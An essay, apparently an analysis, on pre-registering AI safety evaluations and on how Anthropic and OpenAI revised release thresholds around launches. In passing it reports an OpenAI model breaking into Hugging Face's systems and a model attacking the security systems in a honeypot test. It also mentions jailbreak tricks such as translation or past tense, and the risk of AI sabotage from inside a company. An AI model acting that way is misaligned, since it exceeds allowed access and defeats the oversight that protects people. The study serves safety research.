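PREP-Eval would need additions to serve as a safety criterion. By design, it does not specify how to turn results into a deployment decision. It also allows evaluators to revise the analysis and set rules for excluding data after a first look at the results, provided they document this. That is reasonable in research, but it would let a developer exclude tasks with unfavorable results after seeing them. Carro and colleagues also say that the protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, and developers often test new models in a hurry.

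Five of the paper's six examples apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. They show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but they can't show whether the protocol would restrain a team that wanted a particular result.

### A pre-registered safety study

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* is an example of a registered evaluation, and much of it did not go to plan. He asked whether a model's safety scores still hold when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times to produce one answer. He tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four benchmarks that measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests.

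Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the results. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

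| Set-up | Safe responses | Change from direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

All three changes were statistically significant. But Gringras had registered a margin of two percentage points within which he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct answers, so ReAct and multi-agent counted as having no meaningful effect. Without that margin, he could have reported the same figures as either "scaffolds significantly reduce safety" or "most scaffolds make little difference".

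The fall under map-reduce was partly due to the question format. Most questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options. When Gringras put the options back in a smaller experiment, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. In another experiment, he asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 94% to 99% on the bias questions and from 34% to 53% on sycophancy. He graded the two forms differently, which may explain part of the gap. A developer that hadn't registered the format could pick the one that made its model look safer.

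The paper lists nine departures from the registered plan, four of which Gringras eventually reversed. He also added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method and, through a configuration error, gave the scaffolds half the output limit he had promised. He had planned to check the results under 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of analytical choices but used 18 for the main check and 384 for an exploratory one. He had registered a follow-up experiment with fresh questions, but he reused some from the main study and didn't run the registered tests, so he calls the follow-up results descriptive.

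The most instructive departure from the plan was in how responses were scored. The plan was for another AI model to judge whether a response was a refusal, but an earlier version of the paper used keyword searches instead. The two methods agreed only weakly, and keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points under keyword scoring but rose by 3.6 points under the judge, and an apparent rate of information leaks was 39.3% with keywords but 4.4% with the judge.

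Unreadable answers caused a similar problem. On the multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he left them out. He reported both figures.

Registration didn't stop Gringras from using the wrong scoring method at first, but it gave him and his readers a fixed plan to compare that method with. He had no product to release, and he published his own mistakes. A developer with a launch date might have kept whichever scoring method gave the better result.

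### Proposals for a registry

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* covers red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. It recommends that developers register the decision criteria, the categories of harm, the rate of harm the test should be able to detect, and how they will sample prompts.

The detectable rate matters because a small test can miss a rare harm. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, it has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to 520 prompts. If it responds harmfully to one in 100, the chance is only 0.5%. A developer that had registered a test for harm at the one-in-100 rate couldn't later present a clean result as evidence against harm at the one-in-1,000 rate.

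The paper also derives how strong the evidence must be from how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that safe and unsafe models seem equally likely before the test. A clean result should then shift the odds towards "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, that shift requires 915 prompts without a harmful response. A developer can do this calculation before testing, so it has no good reason to choose the sample size later.

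A public registry should not list hazardous prompts, so Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to host a secure one. Only approved people could read the plans, and independent reviewers would assess each one before data collection began. This resembles a registered report in psychology more than an uploaded plan, which is encouraging because people rarely check uploaded plans.

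Their proposal covers experiments on how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. They say these experiments should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold one. To claim there was no such increase, a developer would have to show that the effect lay within limits it had set beforehand; a statistically insignificant result wouldn't be enough.

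A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, is more sceptical about a registry for AI safety research in general. It argues that a registry would miss private work and need support from many researchers, and that competent reviewers may have better uses for their time. If researchers register an experiment and never publish it, outsiders may also guess that they found something dangerous. The post concludes that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits.

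Some of these objections are weaker for a registry of release criteria. It would have far fewer entries than a registry of all safety research, and a regulator could require developers to take part. The secrecy problem remains, but the registry could publish whether a model passed without publishing the tasks.

### When a fixed test goes stale

AI tests go out of date quickly, which is the best argument against specifying them in advance. A benchmark that separated dangerous models from harmless ones last year may now be easy for every model. New tools may let users elicit more capability from a model than evaluators could with the registered elicitation budget. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that models advance from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months, so repeating one for every version could halt evaluation. Anthropic no longer commits to particular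 evaluations in advance.

Tests can also leak, which can distort scores in either direction. If hazardous tasks and their solutions end up in the training data, the model will look more capable than it is. If the test measures refusals, a developer can train the model to refuse those exact prompts, making it look safer than it is. Attackers can often get past such refusals by translating a request or putting it in the past tense.

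To limit leaks, a developer can seal the plan by publishing a hash of the tasks or registering them under an embargo, as Li (2026) did in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. But neither method stops the developer's own staff from training on the tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* instead recommends that independent bodies keep the prompts and control access to them. That would prevent most leaks, but the test could still become obsolete.

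If a planned test becomes obsolete, a developer can amend the plan and date the amendment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026 of how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave with real users after its release. They later made their simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, leaving the forecast behaviours, the scoring rule and the statistical tests unchanged. They say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but the model was already in use by then, so readers have to trust them on this. They also report the results of both sets of forecasts, which lets readers judge how much the change mattered.

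Li's amendment shows how partial knowledge of test results can affect a pre-registered evaluation. He registered four criteria for one model at 00:36 on 1 October 2026 and amended the plan at 15:31 the same day to apply them to a second. The second model had not yet made any predictions on the test, but Li disclosed that three of its design choices drew on the first model's results on that test. Although the dates are accurate and the criteria stayed the same, the second model had an advantage that a fresh test would have removed.

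A developer can avoid many amendments by fixing the decision rule and letting the tests change. The plan would set the threshold, the statistical rule, the decision-maker and the consequence, and say that an outside evaluator will choose 50 new tasks in the week of the test. Those four items still apply when a benchmark becomes outdated. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest something similar for human studies. Researchers would use past studies to estimate how benchmark scores relate to people's ability to cause harm, then forecast each new model's effect from its scores. They would run a full study when the forecast crossed a preset level or as a spot check.

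A flexible test is vulnerable to changes in difficulty. If the new tasks are harder, a 20% limit becomes looser even though the number stays the same. The plan could require the evaluator to run some older models on both the old and new tasks, and to adjust the new set until those models score about the same on each. This would take more than 50 tasks, because an older model might solve five of the old ones and only two of the new ones by chance, and a developer that wanted a harder test could dismiss the difference as noise.

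## Rewriting the criterion around a release

A developer can change its safety criterion in public, date the change correctly and still fit the criterion to a result it already knows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a good place to look for this because it ends with a log of all nine versions since September 2023. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest, since Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that in mid-November 2026 the newest entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August.

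| Version | In force from | Main change | Next new model | Days until its launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Claude 2.1 | 63 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No more prespecified tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests early | Claude Opus 4 | 52 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard | Claude Opus 4 | 8 |
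| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Claude Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for an oversight trust | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons threshold reworded | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again | Claude Opus 5 | 16 |

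### From named tests to arguments

The 2023 policy came closer to pre-registration than any version since. It relied on tests specified in advance, which Anthropic had to repeat every three months. It also set an amount of computing power for elicitation and required a safety buffer, so that a test would trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the dangerous level.

Version 2.0 dropped the fixed tests, the elicitation figure and the buffer. Anthropic now had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new dangers or give a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Those are real problems, but staff write an affirmative case after they have the results. An outsider with the list of tests could in principle have checked the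 verdict under the old rule, but can now only judge whether the argument is persuasive.

Together with the new version, Anthropic (2026) published on its policy page a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of the old one:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
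- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best.
- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It was more open about these lapses than most medical researchers who changed their trial outcomes were about those changes. But in two of the four cases, it also relaxed the rule it had broken. It extended a three-month deadline, which it had missed by three days, to six months, and dropped the requirement for the buffer it had failed to establish.

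The same version weakened a threshold. Under the first policy, a certain level of ability to survive and spread without human help triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of Anthropic's two existing sets of safeguards. Version 2.0 made that level a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because Anthropic no longer believed it called for ASL-3. A week later, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. The timing may be a coincidence, and the new judgement may be correct, but the log contains no results that would help a reader decide.

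In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The promise had worked as a kind of rolling pre-registration, since the ASL-4 tests should have existed before the first ASL-3 model. Anthropic now considered it needlessly complicated, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Under that promise, the ASL-4 tests would have been due by the time Claude Opus 4, the first model released with ASL-3 safeguards, came out 52 days later. Instead, the company promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which means it would write the next criterion after the model that made the upgrade necessary had arrived.

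### The week before Claude Opus 4

Part of the ASL-3 standard specifies which kinds of attacker Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025 it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Opus 4 and had to meet the standard for the first time.

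Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote and explained its reasoning in its log. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them hardly changes the risk. The danger from automated AI research comes mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

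Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected publicly that a company should not weaken a security requirement at the last minute to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor. If a "sophisticated insider" is anyone with access to systems that handle the weights, the term could cover much of the technical staff. Outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may also have trouble stopping outsiders.

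Anthropic's reasons are about the threat and don't depend on anything particular to Opus 4, so they would have been just as good in October 2024, when the company last rewrote the standard. It may have acted on them in May because staff putting the standard into practice for the first time noticed that it covered people it was never meant to cover, or because they found that they could not meet it by the launch date. Both explanations are consistent with the footnote and its date. Anthropic could have settled most of the argument by stating whether the security it had in place on 22 May would have satisfied the old footnote.

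### Three definitions of one threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to develop a case that identified the main risks of models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised some months earlier. It replaced the entire policy two weeks later.

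Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company declined to commit to the recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a duty to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. The February rewrite therefore changed both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them.

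The definition of the research threshold then changed twice more in under five months.

| Version | When AI has automated enough research to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model could achieve in one year the AI progress that took two years between 2018 and 2024 |
| 3.1, April | AI doubles the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities; doubling the productivity of researchers is not enough |
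| 3.4, July | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

Anthropic described the April change in two slightly different ways. It wrote on its policy page that neither of its two main updates significantly changed the substance. It called the changes "mostly clarificatory" in the log, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold to better reflect its intent. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could refer to either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and the company chose the pace of progress.

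The first reading is also harder to meet. In an example from a footnote in version 3.4, a normal year of progress brings a ninefold gain, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who get twice as much done will not necessarily come close to that, because computing power or some other bottleneck may hold them back. A model that doubled their output but sped up progress by only 50% would have crossed the threshold on the second reading but not on the first.

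Anthropic may well have meant the stricter reading all along, but the people who approved the wording could have had a fair idea of which reading Claude Mythos Preview would satisfy. The clarification took effect on 2 April, five days before the company announced the model, so by then it must have trained the model and done much of the testing.

In the July change, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster but progress from other sources slowed by about as much, leaving the overall pace the same. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace might stay steady. The new text also requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help.

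In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. In the footnote's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking it had not.

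When a result is this close to the threshold, small details of the definition can decide the outcome. For example, if the 1.97 is relative to the expected rate, and the fastest past stretch was 5% above that rate, the factor relative to that stretch is 1.88.

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a stock-market filing, that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models, which the July wording permits because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". The announcement is good evidence that the company was not revising the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. It is weaker evidence that the revisions made no difference. They may have delayed the finding by some months, and after February the finding also had lighter consequences, because crossing the threshold no longer carried an unconditional duty to hold back until the risk was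 acceptable.

In May, Anthropic made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set it at significant help for, say, a moderately resourced team with expert backing, towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, but damage on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. A model that helped experts a great deal without replacing the specialist could therefore cross the February threshold but not the May one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, could cross only the May threshold. Anthropic explains in its log only that the new wording tracks the threat better.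 Opus 4.8 came out two days after the change, and the more powerful Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks later.

### Do the revisions cluster before releases?

Four of the eight revisions took effect within the 14 days before Anthropic released a new model. This timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic releases models so often that some revisions would fall that close to a release by chance.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and earlier announcements list 19 launches between the first policy and 1 September 2026, counting models launched together as one launch. In 2023, Anthropic launched Claude 2.1 (21 November). In 2024, it launched Claude 3 (4 March), 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) and the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet (22 October). In 2025, it launched 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Haiku 4.5 (15 October) and Opus 4.5 (24 November). In 2026, it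 launched Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July) and Fable 5.1 (1 September).

Of the 1,078 days in that period, 257 fell within the 14 days before a launch, or 24%. If Anthropic had picked its eight revision dates at random, about two would have landed there. The chance of four or more is

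∑ₖ₌₄⁸ C(8, *k*) 0.238ᵏ 0.762⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 10%.

Even that figure overstates the case, because in 2026 Anthropic sped up both its releases and its revisions.

| Period | Days within 14 days before a launch | Revisions within 14 days before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2023 to the end of 2025 | 140 of 834 (17%) | 2 of 3 |
| 1 January to 1 September 2026 | 117 of 244 (48%) | 2 of 5 |
| Whole period | 257 of 1,078 (24%) | 4 of 8 |

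Two of the five revisions in 2026 came shortly before a launch, which is about what chance would produce, because almost half of all days that year did too. If each period has its own rate, the probability that at least four of the eight revisions would come shortly before a launch rises to 31%. Any excess over chance comes from the two early revisions, in October 2024 and May 2025. No revision came shortly before the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November 2026 on Anthropic's *Announcements* page.

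The result also depends on the length of the window. The July revision came 16 days before Opus 5, so a 16-day window includes it. Five of the eight revisions then fall inside the window, and the simple calculation gives a probability of 3.7%, below the 5% threshold many scientists use for significance. Someone who looked at the dates first could justify 16 days as easily as 14 and report a significant result, which would be the same kind of after-the-fact fitting that the test is meant to detect.

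A non-significant result would not clear Anthropic either, because eight revisions are too few for a reliable test. Suppose each revision had a 50% chance of falling in the 14 days before a launch, about twice the overall rate. The simple test would be significant only if at least five of the eight fell in that window, which would happen 36% of the time.

Launch dates are also a poor substitute for the date that matters, when staff learned a result. The February 2026 rewrite passes this test because the next model was six weeks away. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was struggling to rule out crossing a threshold, and the rewrite replaced that threshold. Closeness to a launch is also a poor guide to whether a revision loosened the policy. The April 2026 change tightened it by giving more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and came 29 days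 before a launch, while the most far-reaching loosening, in February, wasn't close to one.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI has the shortest gap on the public record between publishing a new criterion and releasing a model judged under it. It published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 and released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it judged under that version, the next day. OpenAI must have had most of the test results by the time it published the criterion.

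That version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Such a rule is compatible with pre-registration, since a developer can register in advance how it will respond to a rival's actions. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, and would probably have to do so quickly, with a competing product already on the market.

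Steven Adler criticised the same update for dropping safety tests of fine-tuned models, and pointed out that OpenAI had left that change out of its list of changes. A reader could only have found it by comparing the old and new texts.

Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, a day before Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro. A third version followed in September and widened the policy to cover harmful manipulation. xAI had no final policy to rewrite when it released Grok 4. It had published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't produce one until August, about six weeks after the release.

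### For and against late changes

Anthropic's defence is that it never promised to keep the policy unchanged. It calls the policy a "living document", logs the changes, and promises to publish them by the date they take effect. Anthropic (2026) said the February rewrite came from more than two years' experience of what had and hadn't worked.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of that rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that it was still easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A commitment that its maker can revise at will reassures people mostly to the extent that they overlook the maker's freedom to revise it. GovAI judged that, on balance, being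 honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had gone too far. He sympathised with developers who don't yet know where all the red lines will be, but considered it a bad sign that the company could not name any. In his reading, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each release and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. If he is right, late revisions will become rarer because the policy will contain less to revise.

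Publishing changes answers the charge of secrecy, but Greenblatt's complaint was about the order of events. The promise to publish by the effective date does little to address that, because it requires no advance notice. Anthropic could publish a looser threshold in the morning, apply it immediately to a model whose results it already has, and release the model that afternoon without breaking its policy. In the earlier notation, the log gives a reliable date for *c* but no information about *r*.

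Anthropic's process for amending the policy doesn't help either, because the people who propose amendments have to know the results to do their jobs. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They also approve the risk reports and have the last word on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The board must approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a real check.

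There is still a good argument for letting a developer change its rules late. Staff read a policy most closely when they have to apply it, so they will find many of its mistakes just before a release. The criterion about doubled productivity was ambiguous, and leaving it unchanged in April would only have postponed the dispute. A strict ban on late changes would also tempt a company to keep the wording and stretch its meaning, which is harder for outsiders to see than a change in the text.

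Judging the pending model under both versions of the criterion would remove most of the suspicion, as would reporting both the old and the new outcome of a trial. For Mythos Preview, this would have meant stating whether the model met the February threshold on either reading. For Opus 4, it would have meant adding a sentence about insiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August does part of this. It describes how the policy had changed since the previous risk report, including both reworded thresholds, so readers can see that the thresholds changed before the company measured itself against them.

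### What a public history secures

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, which makes silent edits much harder. For several versions it also provides a redline, a copy with every change marked, so that readers needn't rely on its summary. OpenAI's list of changes lacked this safeguard. The policy page has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, where they would be most useful. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but the log's entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post.

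Anthropic also hosts the history, but copies of such a closely watched document are easy to find, so it could hardly alter an old version unnoticed. The lack of drafts in the history is a more serious gap. If somebody proposed the insider exclusion in January 2025, long before Opus 4 was ready, that would be strong evidence that the company didn't write it to fit the release, while a first draft from the second week of May would be strong evidence that it did. Anthropic could timestamp its drafts as it writes them and reveal them later.

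Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) commits to trying not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it can't achieve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the former goals with their original wording, so anyone can check whether a goal has become less ambitious.

One goal was to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures by 15 May 2026. On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, saying it had shifted people to more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had not concentrated on the physical security controls included in the original text. Another part of the goal was a prototype of "provable inference", a way of proving that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic reported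 success on this too, but now calls the work "inference verification" because it decided the original term implied a narrower approach than necessary.

Anthropic set a goal, due on 1 October, for keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants them to behave. It retired the goal on 19 October. It acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and that it had stopped routinely running a promised check of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop, but Anthropic could only have known it after seeing the results.

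The most convincing success was a goal Anthropic set in February, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. By October, an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. The comparisons covered eight questions against three generations of safeguards. The archive shows that Anthropic had named both the competitors and the standard to beat in February. It had not specified the 24 comparisons, only that there would be a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic wrote that assessment itself.

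## Keeping the criterion but choosing what satisfies it

A developer that never changes the wording or date of its criterion still has to decide whether a particular model meets it. It can decide after seeing the results, and it controls much of what the results will be. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that had reached the highest danger level in its framework. OpenAI had defined that level more than a year earlier but had never published a standard for how much protection would make such a model safe enough to release.

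### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its training, said its largest planned run was still on hold, and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, declared both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

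The April 2025 version of the framework was then in force, and OpenAI (2026) had described it in May as still the foundation of its approach. That version differs in several ways from the original, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in … | all software projects | many hardened, critical real-world systems |
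| … or if, given only a goal, it can … | devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | the same |
| To continue development, OpenAI must … | bring the risk down to High or lower | halt until it has specified safeguard and security standards for Critical, then "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| To release the model, OpenAI must … | bring the risk down to Medium or lower | "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

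The threshold clearly came before the result. OpenAI's August announcement traced the framework back to December 2023, but the wording it relied on dates from April 2025, about 16 months before the company tested Astra. The 2025 change made Critical easier to reach because a model no longer had to be able to break into all software. OpenAI therefore can't have changed the definition to keep Astra below Critical. The company also interpreted the definition strictly. The framework doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI could have argued that the two covered by the expert tests in *Path to Astra*, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, were too few.

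The standard for safeguards has held up less well. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI had to repeat its tests on the model with safeguards in place, and could release it only if the risk came down to Medium. In cybersecurity, Medium meant roughly a model that more than doubles an attacker's speed at key tasks but can't find and exploit valuable flaws by itself. That definition was imprecise, but an outsider could at least have asked what Astra scored with its safeguards. The 2025 version dropped both the Medium level and the score with safeguards. Instead, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges each case and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

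OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient, and the new framework included an appendix of example safeguards. But it set no standard for the Critical level, as the blog AI Lab Watch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI was still planning the update. The rules on safeguards dated from 2025, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* said that most of the document dated from 2023. *Path to Astra* judges the safeguards under the existing framework and mentions no new standard.

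### Did the framework work?

OpenAI has a good case that it did. It acted when it could not rule out Critical capability, without waiting for proof. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman presents the slowdown as something the company had always said it would do.

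OpenAI also published some of its development rules before relying on them. In the 18 August post, it described how it would isolate training from the internet. It also said that staff had 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority monitoring alarm was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. The large training run restarted ten days later.

The threshold was not the only reason for the delay, however. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and *Path to Astra* says the two-week pause followed that incident. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how long Astra's delay would have been with the threshold alone.

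The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to defend as something fixed in advance. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts aimed at getting help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still lets through about one attempt in 12. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is

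1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

This isn't an estimate of the real risk, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the model's refusals. But it shows that the same figure can look reassuring or alarming when there is no pass mark. OpenAI's framework calls for the company to set one by choosing a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. It may have done so internally for Astra, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give the threshold.

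Another of its results came from a "honeypot" test, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, when it already knew how a model had misbehaved. That is a sensible way to design a test, but again nobody had said beforehand what result would be good enough.

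OpenAI could have fixed this without foreseeing Astra years earlier. On 7 August it knew that it might need Critical safeguards but had not finished strengthening and testing them. It had 25 days to publish pass marks before announcing its verdict. If it had published them before running the final tests, the criteria for both the safeguards and the threshold would have come before the results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account of its safeguards from training to deployment, came out on 18 November, eleven weeks after the release.

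### A threshold that did not mean what it said

A developer can also decide afterwards that the words of a threshold should not be taken literally. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" certain teams with expert backing. In the model's system card, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help if the wording was taken "at face value". It still concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about. It said it would probably revise the text, and did so 40 days later.

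Anthropic was open about this, and it may well be right that the wording was bad. But for those 40 days, by its own account, its model was over the published threshold as literally worded, and dating the threshold correctly did not prevent that.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects this pattern to continue and writes that he takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects the company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", and to accept some real disadvantages from doing so. He would still allow some loosening, because companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax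 them.

### Which version, and how hard a test

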